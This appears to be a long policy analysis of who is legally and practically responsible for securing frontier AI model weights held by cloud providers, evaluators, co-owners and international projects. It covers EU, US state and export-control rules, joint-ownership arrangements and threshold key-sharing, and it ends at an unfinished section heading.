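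A large developer can try to negotiate better terms with the chip maker, such as direct notice of security flaws, a deadline for revoking stolen keys, and evidence of how the chip maker protects its own signing keys. A small developer will probably have to accept the standard terms and choose which chips to trust. Either developer can require the partner to install firmware updates within a fixed time, and can refuse to release keys to machines that are out of date.

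The developer often becomes the most important new responsible party, because it is the safest one to run the key service. An intruder who took over that service could authorise the release of the weights at every partner's site, and no partner could prevent it. The developer can reduce this risk by dividing control of the key among several organisations. If it keeps sole control, it can't fairly blame a partner when someone misuses the key.

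## What laws require of developers and of those who hold weights

Recent AI laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois put nearly all of the responsibility for protecting weights on developers. A company that only holds a copy usually falls outside these laws and is covered only by older, more general rules, if any. How a law applies when a third party has the weights depends on whom it binds, what they must do, whether the duty extends to copies held by others, and who must report a theft.

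### The EU's AI Act

In the AI Act, a model's "provider" is its developer, not a cloud provider. Article 55 requires the developer of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

"Adequate" is vague, so most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025), which companies may choose to sign. Following the code is one way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but it is not conclusive evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission is to begin enforcing them a year later.

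Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory must name the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside groups with roughly the abilities of ten experienced professionals who have several months and up to €1 million to spend. This is close to what RAND says a system at SL3 should stop. If the Financial Times's unnamed sources are right that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, both companies are near the chapter's minimum.

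The code defines insider threats by access to "sensitive organisational resources" rather than employment. That wording could cover a cloud provider's technician, although most of the code's examples are people inside the developer's organisation. The related background checks apply to employees and contractors who could reasonably obtain access to the weights.

For weights that the developer hasn't released, the code lists six aims, each with a suggested measure:

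- account for every copy, using a secure register of the devices and locations that store one
- prevent copying to unmanaged devices, with access controls and alerts
- encrypt the weights in storage and transport
- decrypt them only for legitimate use, and only into temporary memory
- protect them during use with confidential computing, "as appropriate"
- admit only necessary staff to data centres, and inspect the sites regularly for unauthorised people or devices

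A signatory may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same aim.

The register is similar to OCTAVE Allegro's container map and has the same weakness. It must cover "all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations", so the developer's duty clearly extends to copies held by others. But a developer whose model runs on Amazon Bedrock would have to get the list of locations from AWS. In the earlier example of the unlabelled backup drives, the developer would fall short of the code because its register omitted the vault, while the storage company would not have breached the code because it never signed it.

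The code also affects evaluators indirectly. A developer normally has to appoint outside evaluators, who must have appropriate information security protocols to qualify. The developer therefore has to judge an evaluator's security before sharing a model, and the evaluator answers to the developer for any failure, not to the Commission.

The law can also treat a holder as a developer. Under the AI Act, an organisation that modifies a general-purpose model may become the provider of the modified version. A commercial partner that retrains the weights extensively might therefore become a provider, while one that only runs them would not.

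A signatory's security duties end when it securely deletes the model or publishes the weights. They also end if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This last exemption is reasonable, since a thief would gain little from the weaker model. However, a comparison of general capability may exempt a mediocre model that is unusually good at something dangerous, such as finding software flaws.

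Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of their model's involvement. The Act's own definition of a serious incident lists harms such as deaths and property damage, but not stolen weights, and the Act's definitions override the code's. A company might therefore argue that it doesn't have to report stolen weights. This argument looks weak for a signatory, because the code sets a specific deadline for reporting weight theft, but it is more plausible for a company that never signed.

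### California, New York and Illinois

The three American state laws share most of their wording. They apply to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, have a duty to protect weights. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, so a developer can't avoid them by moving its offices or servers.

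California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply with weak security if its framework promises nothing stronger. The developer may redact details from the published framework to protect its security or trade secrets.

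SB 53 lets a developer decide how far its framework extends to third parties. If it promises that every host will meet its standards, a lapse at a cloud provider could put the developer in breach of the law. That risk gives a cautious developer some reason to say less about third parties. But if the framework describes only the developer's own offices and networks, the public may learn nothing about copies of the weights held elsewhere.

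The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate (2026), imposes almost the same duty but requires the developer to describe its practices "in detail". The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would require large developers to publish frameworks from January 2028 and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor could see unredacted documents and would assess the developer's internal controls. The audit provisions don't mention a right to enter a cloud provider's data centre,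 so an auditor would probably need the provider's permission to inspect one.

These laws require Google's framework to cover Google's own frontier models. Any copy of Claude in Google's data centres is covered by Anthropic's framework, so Google could publish an accurate account of how it protects Gemini without describing how it protects Claude.

### When a theft is reportable

All three American laws count a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovers a foreign intelligence agency has copied its best model therefore has no duty under these laws to report the theft, unless the incident meets another part of the definition.

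Suppose someone steals a model's weights in March 2027, and a criminal group uses them in September to attack a hospital, killing a patient. If the developer learns of the connection on 1 October, it has 15 days to tell California's emergency services office. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once the developer has good reason to believe that a reportable incident has occurred. The authorities could remain unaware of the theft for more than six months. If nobody connects the attack to the stolen copy, the developer may never have to report the theft.

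Each law also requires disclosure within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This requirement doesn't help much in March, because a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone usually isn't a critical safety incident.

The text first passed by the New York State Senate, since replaced, contained a broader rule. Theft of weights or unauthorised access to them was a reportable safety incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". That test would have covered many thefts before anyone was hurt.

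A government that learned promptly of a confirmed theft of a whole model could warn hospitals or look for the thief's computers. The case for the narrower rule is that developers face constant attempted intrusions, and a state office with few security experts could receive many reports it can't use. Early reports also create another record of a developer's weaknesses for someone to steal. These concerns apply more to failed attempts and minor access violations than to the confirmed theft of a whole model, which would be rare and which nobody can reverse.

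Not all developers want the duty to report to depend on injury. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals mainly for the US federal government, would require any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights to be reported within 15 days, even if no one was hurt.

All three states also let members of the public report critical safety incidents. A cloud provider or one of its technicians could therefore report one, but none of the laws requires a company to report incidents merely because it holds the weights.

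### NIS2 and the duties of cloud providers

The EU's NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, binds many holders of weights directly. It sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in important sectors, including cloud and data-centre companies. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and many missed the deadline.

A cloud provider covered by NIS2 must manage the risks to the systems it uses to provide its services. Its measures must include access control, staff security, incident handling and the security of its own suppliers. Senior managers must approve and oversee these measures. For the most important companies, national law must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

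These duties apply whatever the customer stores, even if the provider doesn't know that a machine contains a frontier model. But NIS2 requires measures proportionate to the risk, and a provider can't easily judge the risk of a file it knows nothing about.

NIS2 also exempts most small companies, generally those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, which probably include many evaluators. It excludes public bodies working in national security, defence or law enforcement too, so a government site that tests a model for military risks could be outside both NIS2 and the AI laws.

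Other rules bind holders directly but protect information other than model weights. American defence contractor rules cover sensitive government information, and Article 28 of the GDPR covers personal data. The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* addresses "Data Custodians" alongside developers and system operators, but it is voluntary.

The main laws compare as follows:

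| Law | Whom it binds | Duty to protect weights | Does the duty follow a copy? | Who reports a theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of the most capable models | Adequate cybersecurity, with detailed measures for signatories | Yes, but it remains the developer's duty | Developer, within five days under the code |
| California's SB 53, in force | Frontier developers, with the weights duty only for large ones | Publish security practices and follow them | As far as the developer's framework extends | Developer, within 15 days, if someone is hurt or killed |
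| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same | Same, but in detail | Same | Developer, within 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Same | Same, with yearly audits from 2028 in the engrossed bill | Same | Developer, within 72 hours, on the same condition |
| NIS2 | Cloud providers and others in listed sectors | Secure their own systems | A new holder has its own duty if NIS2 covers it | Holder, with a warning within 24 hours |

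### A theft from a data centre in the EU

Suppose that in spring 2027 an American developer that has signed the EU code rents machines from a large cloud provider in Ireland. A criminal group pays one of the provider's technicians to copy the developer's weights from a running machine. The provider discovers the theft a week later and tells the developer 72 hours after that, the longest delay its contract allows.

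| Time after the provider's discovery | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Cloud provider | Send an early warning to the national authority under NIS2 |
| 72 hours | Cloud provider | Send the authority a fuller notification, and tell the developer under the contract |
| 8 days | Developer | Send a first report to the AI Office under the code |
| About a month after the fuller notification | Cloud provider | Send the authority a final report |
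| No deadline yet | Developer | Report to the American states if someone is hurt or killed |

The developer needs a contract that requires the provider to report a theft of the weights, because NIS2 may not require the provider to tell it. NIS2 requires a provider, where appropriate, to tell customers about significant incidents that are likely to affect its service to them. Copying the weights doesn't disrupt the service, so the provider could argue that it owes the developer no notice. The provider would still have to notify the Irish authority if the theft counted as a significant incident, which a malicious breach of customers' data probably would. Without the contract, the authority might learn of the theft before the developer did, and the developer's five days would not begin until someone told it.

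NIS2 doesn't require the Irish authority to inform the AI Office. During the first week, the authority might know that someone had stolen data from a cloud provider but not that it was a frontier model. The AI Office, which would understand the danger of losing that model, might not know about the theft.

The two companies' preventive duties overlap more neatly. Both must consider who enters the data centre, the provider because it runs the building and the developer because the code covers physical access to its weights. The developer can't vet the technician, but the regulator can ask the developer why it chose this provider, what the contract required and whether it considered confidential computing. The Irish authority can ask the provider why one technician could copy a machine's memory unnoticed.

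Neither set of rules clearly requires anyone to compare the provider's maintenance records with the developer's logs, so even two investigations could fail to close the gap that shared-responsibility tables leave.

If the thief instead took the copy from a 20-person evaluator, NIS2 probably wouldn't apply, so the evaluator wouldn't have to warn an authority within 24 hours. The developer would have to report the theft under the code, but only after the evaluator told it. The evaluator might not have enough staff to notice the theft, or a regulator that could penalize it.

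### Export control and the act of sending

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, the government can require a licence before someone sends a controlled item abroad. The regulations assign responsibility to the exporter, who is generally the person who decides to send the item and controls its departure, even if someone else owns it.

In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Framework. The rule created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and a group of close allies. The rule didn't cover published weights.

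In May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, BIS announced it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS said the framework would burden American companies and damage relations with countries in the less favoured groups. Developers therefore never had to seek licences for their weights under the rule, but its design still helps show who would be responsible.

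A developer that rents machines in another country and copies the weights there itself is the exporter. In a 2009 opinion on cloud computing, BIS said that a company supplying computing power is not ordinarily the exporter of what its customers send through the service. The cloud provider owns the foreign server, but the developer decided to put the weights on it.

The answer may differ on a service like Bedrock, because AWS makes the regional copies. If AWS decides which countries receive copies, it looks more like the exporter for those transfers. The developer could still be responsible if it delivered the weights in the United States knowing that AWS would send them abroad without a required licence. A contract listing the permitted countries would help both companies show who decided what.

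Under American export regulations, sending data abroad is not an export if the data stays encrypted from end to end, nobody in between has the means to decrypt it, the encryption meets certain standards, and the sender doesn't deliberately store it in certain countries, such as China or Russia. Knowingly giving someone abroad the key can require the same permission as sending the readable data. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup of model weights in a foreign data centre without exporting them, but would export them if its key service decrypted them there.

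American export controls generally still apply to American technology after it leaves the country, so a foreign partner that sent controlled weights to a third country could need permission for that transfer too. Neither the AI Act nor the state laws place such a direct duty on an ordinary holder of weights.

Export controls apply only when technology moves between countries or, in some cases, is released to foreign nationals. A developer in San Francisco that sends its weights to an American evaluator in the same city exports nothing, even if the evaluator's security is poor. A licence can include security conditions, but those conditions don't cover transfers that need no licence. Export controls are therefore much better at keeping weights out of certain countries than at making sure every holder protects its copy.

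### Whom the law should bind

The main argument for making the developer legally responsible is that one party should answer for the model wherever its weights are held. The developer decides who receives a copy and knows better than any host what the model can do. If the law divided the duty, each party could blame another after a theft. A developer that stays responsible has a strong reason to choose holders carefully and delete copies it no longer needs.

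Regulators also find a few developers easier to supervise than many holders of weights. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's security chapter assumed the systemic-risk rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. An office with limited staff can read 15 security reports closely, but not reports from every host, evaluator and backup company that might have a copy of the weights.

The argument for placing legal duties on holders is that they control the machines. Only the provider in Ireland could have searched the technician, inspected the server or cut its connection. A large fine on the developer might lead it to write a better contract, but wouldn't give it access to the building.

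Developers can pass their legal duties on to a holder by contract when they have enough bargaining power, can check the holder's work and can take their business elsewhere. These conditions are often not met for the holders that matter most. For example, a developer may depend on one cloud provider for most of its computing capacity, and it can hardly threaten to leave in the middle of training a model.

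Requiring every holder to secure the weights would cause its own problems. A cloud provider might need to inspect customers' files to find out whether the requirement applied to it, which would weaken the privacy customers pay for and could give its staff more access to the weights. Small evaluators might stop testing if they couldn't afford the required security.

Anthropic's proposal would keep most duties on the developer, whose security programme would have to include access controls for trusted partners. But it would also require independent evaluators, and any third party that could misuse its privileged or pre-release access, to maintain security suited to that access. An evaluator testing a version without safeguards would clearly be covered. It is less clear whether an ordinary cloud host would be, because "privileged access" could mean permission to use the model or the technical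 ability to read its weights.

Anthropic has an interest in how the law assigns responsibility, since it would have to obey the law and would benefit if its partners shared the burden. Even so, it makes sense to place a legal duty directly on a holder that knows what it has. A law could apply that duty once the developer has told the holder in writing that it will receive a frontier model's weights. The holder could then refuse the copy or accept a few specific obligations, such as reporting a theft to the developer and the authorities within 24 hours. The developer would remain responsible for sending the copy and for any copy it had failed to disclose.

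## Weights with no single owning organisation

OCTAVE Allegro allows an information asset to have several owners. Caralli and colleagues tell assessors to involve all of them, and say the security requirements "must reflect the requirements of all the owners". But they wrote this rule for "organizational units" within one organisation, such as a hospital's billing and records departments, where a manager above both can settle disagreements.

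Organisations that share a model may have no common authority over them. Two companies can have rights to the same weights, several institutes can train a model on a joint grant, and researchers have proposed that governments build one together. According to *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023), parties that pool their data, computing power or staff may share control because they want part of the profits or because they disagree about how to develop and release the model. A company might also share control with an outsider to show that it is obeying a law.

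### When the owners want different things

Suppose two countries pay equally to train a model, which runs in a data centre in one of them. The host country demands secrecy: nobody may decrypt the weights outside its data centre or without its approval. The partner country demands guaranteed access: it must be able to run the model at any time, even if the host has cut it off. The assessors could consider four arrangements:

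- The only copy stays with the host. This satisfies the host, which can then cut the partner off.
- The partner gets a copy and the key. This satisfies the partner but breaks the host's rule.
- The partner gets an encrypted copy and the host keeps the key. The host is satisfied, but the partner has a file it can't use in the very quarrel it is preparing for.
- A neutral third country runs the model for both. The partner might accept this, but it also breaks the host's rule.

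None of the four reflects the requirements of both owners. The assessors have to choose an arrangement that both the host and the partner would accept, but no such arrangement exists in this case.

The rule works when owners disagree only about how strict to be. If one department would let ten people read a file and another would let only four of those ten, the four get access. The rule fails when one owner wants to limit access and another wants to guarantee it, because no arrangement is stricter in both respects. A manager can order one department to give way, but two countries have to negotiate, and OCTAVE Allegro has no step for that. Its users must also name the single most important requirement on a worksheet, which would be confidentiality for the host and availability for the partner.

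Proposals for multinational AI projects include both guaranteed access for members and security against theft. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI resources but too few to stay at the frontier alone. It lists guaranteed access among the main benefits because a foreign supplier can restrict or end its service. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a joint project among allies whose computing cluster would have to withstand espionage by states. Keeping the model in one place would make theft less likely, but members might still want their own copies of the weights.

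The method's single scale of harm is also a difficulty, because two owners can agree on every fact and still rank the same risks differently. Caralli and colleagues want criteria that reflect senior management's view and apply across the organisation, since otherwise results from different departments may not be comparable.

Suppose the host and the partner agree that a theft would have a high impact on safety and reputation, a medium one on finance and fines, and a low one on productivity. They also agree that losing access to the model would have a high impact on finance and productivity, a medium one on reputation, and a low one on safety and fines. The host ranks safety at 5, reputation at 4, finance at 3, fines at 2 and productivity at 1. The partner ranks productivity at 5, finance at 4, reputation at 3, safety at 2 and fines at 1. OCTAVE Allegro's scoring then gives:

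| Owner | Theft of the weights | Loss of access |
|---|---|---|
| Host | 38 | 27 |
| Partner | 30 | 36 |

Adding the two owners' scores puts theft first, by 68 to 63. But if the partner had paid twice as much and its scores counted double, loss of access would come first, by 99 to 98. The ranking therefore depends on how much each owner should count, which can't be calculated from the scores.

The custodian also needs to know whose orders to follow. Suppose the data centre suspects a break-in, and the host tells it to delete the weights while the partner tells it to keep them. Deleting the last copy is irreversible. The owners should agree on a default in advance, such as stopping the service and keeping only an encrypted copy until they decide. This would temporarily cut off the partner's access but preserve the model for both sides.

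### Two companies with rights to one model

OpenAI trains its own models, and Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032, under the agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced in April. The licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can serve its products from any company's cloud, although Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) still described the April terms as current at the end of October.

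Microsoft's April announcement doesn't mention weights. Its previous announcement (Microsoft, 2025) said the company retained rights to model weights, architecture and the code for running models, among other things. The amendment probably left these rights in place, but neither announcement specifies who must secure the weights.

Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research, including models that OpenAI meant only for internal use, were to end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence. If those terms still apply, Microsoft's rights to a file of weights may depend on OpenAI's plans for the model. A model that OpenAI built for its own researchers and later decided to sell would presumably move from the shorter term to the longer one, even if its weights had not changed.

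Legally, OpenAI looks like the owner and Microsoft like a licensee. But OCTAVE Allegro's questions for identifying an owner point to both companies, since both depend on the models and would suffer from their loss. Each can set requirements for the machines it runs. Microsoft directly controls its own buildings and staff, and OpenAI can enforce its requirements on Microsoft only as far as their contract allows.

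It is harder for OpenAI to revoke Microsoft's access than an ordinary contractor's. A developer that distrusts a backup company can usually end the contract. But OpenAI has granted Microsoft rights until 2032, so it presumably can't withdraw a model just because it dislikes Microsoft's security, unless the contract allows it. Microsoft could in principle switch off OpenAI's machines in its data centres, but doing so would probably break its own promises.

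Microsoft also has a smaller share of its business at stake than OpenAI does. It earned $10 billion from its dealings with OpenAI in the quarter ending in September, nearly 11 per cent of its revenue, according to Infobae. It also owned about 24 per cent of OpenAI. A theft that ruined OpenAI would therefore hurt Microsoft badly but leave it with most of its business. Because the licence is no longer exclusive, OpenAI could grant similar rights to other companies, each with its own view of how much protection the weights need.

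In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI described a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which approved either company's decision to deploy a model above a certain level of capability. Microsoft's 2025 and 2026 announcements don't mention the board. A similar body could settle disputes over security, but it would have to act much earlier, because someone can steal a model months before either company is ready to deploy it.

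### A research consortium

Ten German research centres, universities and companies collaborated on OpenGPT-X, a language-model project. According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS led the project, and the grant agreement specified each partner's role. TU Dresden handled evaluation and the procedures for saving checkpoints. In such consortia, partnership agreements usually specify who can make which decisions.

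OpenGPT-X was an open project, so keeping the finished weights secret wasn't its main concern, but a consortium that wanted to keep a model closed could use the same structure. The partners would set security requirements in their agreement, and the lead institute would make sure everyone met them. The funder would have the strongest sanction, since it could stop paying the grant.

Dividing a project by task can leave security out. The work packages in OpenGPT-X covered infrastructure, data filtering, training and evaluation. A partner responsible for checkpoints might reasonably think its job is to make sure training can resume after a fault, and give little thought to who else could copy the files. The agreement should list security as a separate task and name the partner responsible for it.

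The lead institute's ability to revoke access depends on where the copies are. It can close accounts on its own cluster, but it has to ask a partner to delete a copy from the partner's machines. It also has less influence over partners once the project ends, because the funder has no more money to withhold and staff move to other jobs. The weights may stay on university servers for years, so the partners' duties should last as long as any copy exists, even after the grant ends.

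### An international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a fairly detailed plan for joint control by governments, including a draft treaty. Its author presents the plan as a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that governments set up to run communications satellites. The founding countries would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. A new international organisation would own the models and hire one or more AI companies to develop them.

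The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Security requirements aren't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently set them by itself unless they were part of a responsible scaling policy, which would need two-thirds of the votes.

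Enforcement would depend on the countries that host the data centres. Half of the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. To stop the American government from taking over, Forethought proposes kill switches accessible to the leaders of every founding country. It also proposes encrypting the weights, giving each of the nine founding countries a part, and requiring six to agree before anyone could decrypt them, if this is technically feasible.

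The encryption wouldn't enforce the voting rule. The United States could veto a release of the weights, because the other voters have at most 48 per cent of the vote between them. But any six of the other eight founders could unlock the encrypted file without the United States, even though the treaty would forbid it. If the American veto matters, unlocking the file has to require an American share of the key.

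If any one founder could use the kill switches alone, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so by mistake or for bad reasons, there would be about a 61 per cent chance of a needless shutdown. Requiring three founders to act together would lower this to about 5 per cent, but would also make a real takeover slower to stop. Each switch stops the model only at its own site.

Other proposals allow more than one arrangement. Abecassis and colleagues would let the founding members choose between licensing their models, running them centrally and publishing them, though they assume licensing for illustration. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* includes the option of sending the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country if the information system is secure enough. That would satisfy the partner country in the earlier example, but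 it would also turn one heavily defended copy into several, each under a different government.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. One suggestion is that members worried about the project's security could hold back their investment. This gives them some power while the model still needs money, but very little after training. The paper also raises the more basic objection that people don't agree on how to govern such an organisation, or on how it could meet every stakeholder's demands at once. If a project left this disagreement until after training, the weights would already be worth stealing while members were still trying to resolve it.

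### Training spread over volunteers' machines

In the simplest form of distributed training, every machine trains a complete copy of the model on different data, and the machines regularly combine their changes. This works for a model that everyone will be allowed to download, but if the model is secret, every participant holds the full weights, and with hundreds of volunteers a leak would be almost certain.

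A related technique, federated learning, lets each participant keep its data on its own systems. Abecassis and colleagues cite work by the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol as evidence that national centres can train together without pooling sensitive data. The weights still need separate protection, because in ordinary federated learning every centre receives the model.

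Another approach is to give each party a different part of the model's parameters, so that nobody has them all. Martic, Leike and colleagues proposed this in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) and studied how hard it would be to rebuild the missing part. They assumed an attacker had some of a trained model's parameters and either all of its training data or a simulator of its environment, then measured how much further training would restore the original performance.

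Martic and colleagues tested how hard it is to rebuild the missing part of a split model, using image recognition models and agents trained to play video games and navigate 3D environments. The agents were harder to rebuild because the attacker had no record of how the trained agent had behaved. The number of missing parameters mattered less than their type and location. A party with a small part of the model might therefore add more protection than a party with a large part, if the small part is harder to rebuild. Martic and colleagues concluded that splitting could be feasible in some settings where training is very expensive.

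That describes frontier models well, but the experiments predate modern language models, and volunteers may be better placed than the attackers in the study. Each machine training part of a divided model must receive intermediate results from the machine before it and pass on its own. A volunteer could record this traffic and use it to train a substitute for a neighbouring part.

An attacker might also collect the parts by joining many times under different names. Volunteers come and go, so the project has to give the same part to several machines. If it divides the model into 20 parts and gives each new machine one at random, an attacker would need about 72 machines, on average, to get every part (20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20)). The parts change as training continues, so the attacker would need to get all of them at about the same time, ideally near the end. Even so, 72 machines would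 be a small expense for a criminal group and wouldn't stand out among thousands of volunteers.

Whoever writes the project's software effectively sets the security requirements. The software can enforce some of them, for example by refusing machines that fail attestation, but few home computers have the hardware to run a large model in a protected environment. A coordinator can revoke a volunteer's access to new parts and updates, but can't make them delete what they already have. If participants follow a shared protocol with no coordinating organisation, nobody can revoke access.

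Cheng and colleagues proposed models that work only with the owner's permission, and they hope this will lead to AI that a community builds and profits from. But in their design each model has one owner with one secret key, so a community would still have to either choose someone to keep the key or divide it.

| Case | Who can set requirements | Who can enforce them | Who can revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|
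| Microsoft and OpenAI | Each for its own machines, and both through their contract | Each at its own sites, and a court or arbitrator between them | OpenAI only as their contract allows, and Microsoft at its own data centres |
| Research consortium | The partners, in their agreement | Lead institute, with the funder's help while the grant lasts | Lead institute on its own cluster, and each partner on its own machines |
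| Forethought's project | The founders by vote, with a US majority on most matters | The organisation, its contractors and the host countries | Founders with a kill switch, for a running site only |
| Volunteers | Whoever writes the software | The software, to a limited degree | A coordinator for future updates, and nobody for parts already sent |

### A lead custodian or a jointly owned company

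The easiest remedy is to appoint a lead custodian, such as a consortium's leading institute. The owners agree on one set of requirements, and the lead keeps the list of copies, approves access and instructs the other custodians. This prevents contradictory orders as long as the owners agree to communicate with the other custodians only through the lead.

The lead custodian doesn't settle disagreements among the owners, and may itself be one of the owners. If the host country in the earlier example became lead custodian, the partner would gain nothing. The arrangement suits universities that broadly want the same thing better than it suits governments that fear one another. The owners should also name a successor to take over if the lead runs out of money or loses their trust.

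A jointly owned company goes further because it gives the weights a single owner again. Forethought's organisation would own the models outright, and its members would have shares and votes instead of separate claims to the weights. The organisation could fill in one OCTAVE profile, use one scale of harm and give orders to its contractors. The host and the partner would still disagree, but they would vote as shareholders, and the result would bind both.

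Having a jointly owned company hold the weights works only while the members accept its decisions. If the company's data centre is on the host country's territory, the host's police can enter it whatever the shareholders have decided. If each member gets a licensed copy that it can run without asking, the company is also no longer the only owner in practice. Abecassis and colleagues want quick decisions, without the long search for consensus that has slowed some international projects. But deciding quickly usually means outvoting some members, and those members are the most likely to want their own copy.

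### Joint controllers under the GDPR

Under Article 26 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, two or more parties that jointly decide why and how to process personal data are joint controllers. They must have a transparent arrangement that sets out who will carry out which duties, and make the essence of it available to the people whose data they use. Those people can exercise their rights against any of the controllers, whatever the arrangement says.

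Under Article 82, a controller responsible for harm from unlawful processing may have to pay for all of it, then recover part of the money from the others involved. In 2018, in a case about a Facebook fan page, the EU's Court of Justice held that a party can be a joint controller without access to the data, and that joint controllers need not be equally responsible.

This would be a useful model for weights because it stops owners from avoiding liability by blaming one another. Suppose the host and the partner agreed that the host would handle security, and someone stole the weights from the host's data centre and used them to attack a hospital. Under a similar rule, the hospital could claim against either country. The partner would then have a good reason to inspect the host's security, even though it never operated the machines.

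As with Article 28, the owners of a model would have to copy the joint-controller rule into a contract or a treaty. A contract between the owners normally gives a hospital rights only if it says so explicitly. The rule also divides duties between joint controllers and requires them to have an arrangement, but it provides no procedure for reaching one when one controller wants secrecy and another wants access.

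### A key that several parties hold

The owners can also enforce their agreement through encryption. They encrypt the weights and divide the key into *n* shares, so that any *k* of the *n* parties can decrypt the weights but a smaller group can't.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. For a key that needs three of five parties, it uses the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the secret key is 7. A computer chooses a random curve whose value at zero is 7, such as

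*f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x²*,

and gives each party one point on it. The five values, for *x* = 1 to 5, are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Any three parties can reconstruct the curve and find its value at zero. The first three, for instance, can calculate (3 × 12) − (3 × 23) + 40 = 7. Two parties can draw a parabola through their points from any starting value, so they can't tell which one is right. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that removes even partial clues.

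Suppose each of five parties has an independent 10 per cent chance of being compromised. A 3-of-5 key is exposed if a thief gets three, four or five shares, which happens with probability

(10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²) + (5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9) + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9 per cent. A 1-of-5 key, which any party can use alone, is exposed unless all five stay safe. That probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

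Refusal works the other way round. If each party instead has a 10 per cent chance of refusing to help, one refusal is enough to block a 5-of-5 key, so the owners are locked out about 41 per cent of the time. A 3-of-5 key is blocked only if at least three parties refuse. The full set of choices is:

| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that a thief can unlock the weights | Chance that refusals block the owners |
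|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The 10 per cent figures are illustrative, but the trade-off exists at any figure. Owners will want a higher threshold if they fear theft and a lower one if they fear being locked out. If the model is dangerous, there is a good argument for a threshold of four rather than two, because a leak is permanent while parties that refuse can change their minds. But losing a share has the same effect as a permanent refusal, so with a 5-of-5 key, one fire could make every encrypted copy useless.

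Dividing the key offers a compromise between the host and the partner. If three neutral countries join them in a 3-of-5 arrangement, the host can't cut the partner off, and the partner can't open the file, without persuading two others. Neither gets the absolute guarantee it asked for, but this is probably the most that owners with opposite demands can expect.

On the same assumptions, Forethought's threshold of six out of nine would let a thief succeed about 0.006 per cent of the time, and refusals would block the founders about 0.8 per cent of the time. Simply cutting the file into nine pieces wouldn't produce this result, because the founders would need every piece to rebuild it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) likewise defines shared governance as an arrangement in which a model can run or train only if all parties agree. One refusal can therefore block the use of a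 model split with no spare parts, just as it can with a 5-of-5 key. To let any six founders unlock the model, the project would divide the key and could then give every founder a complete encrypted copy of the model.

### Where the calculation is too optimistic

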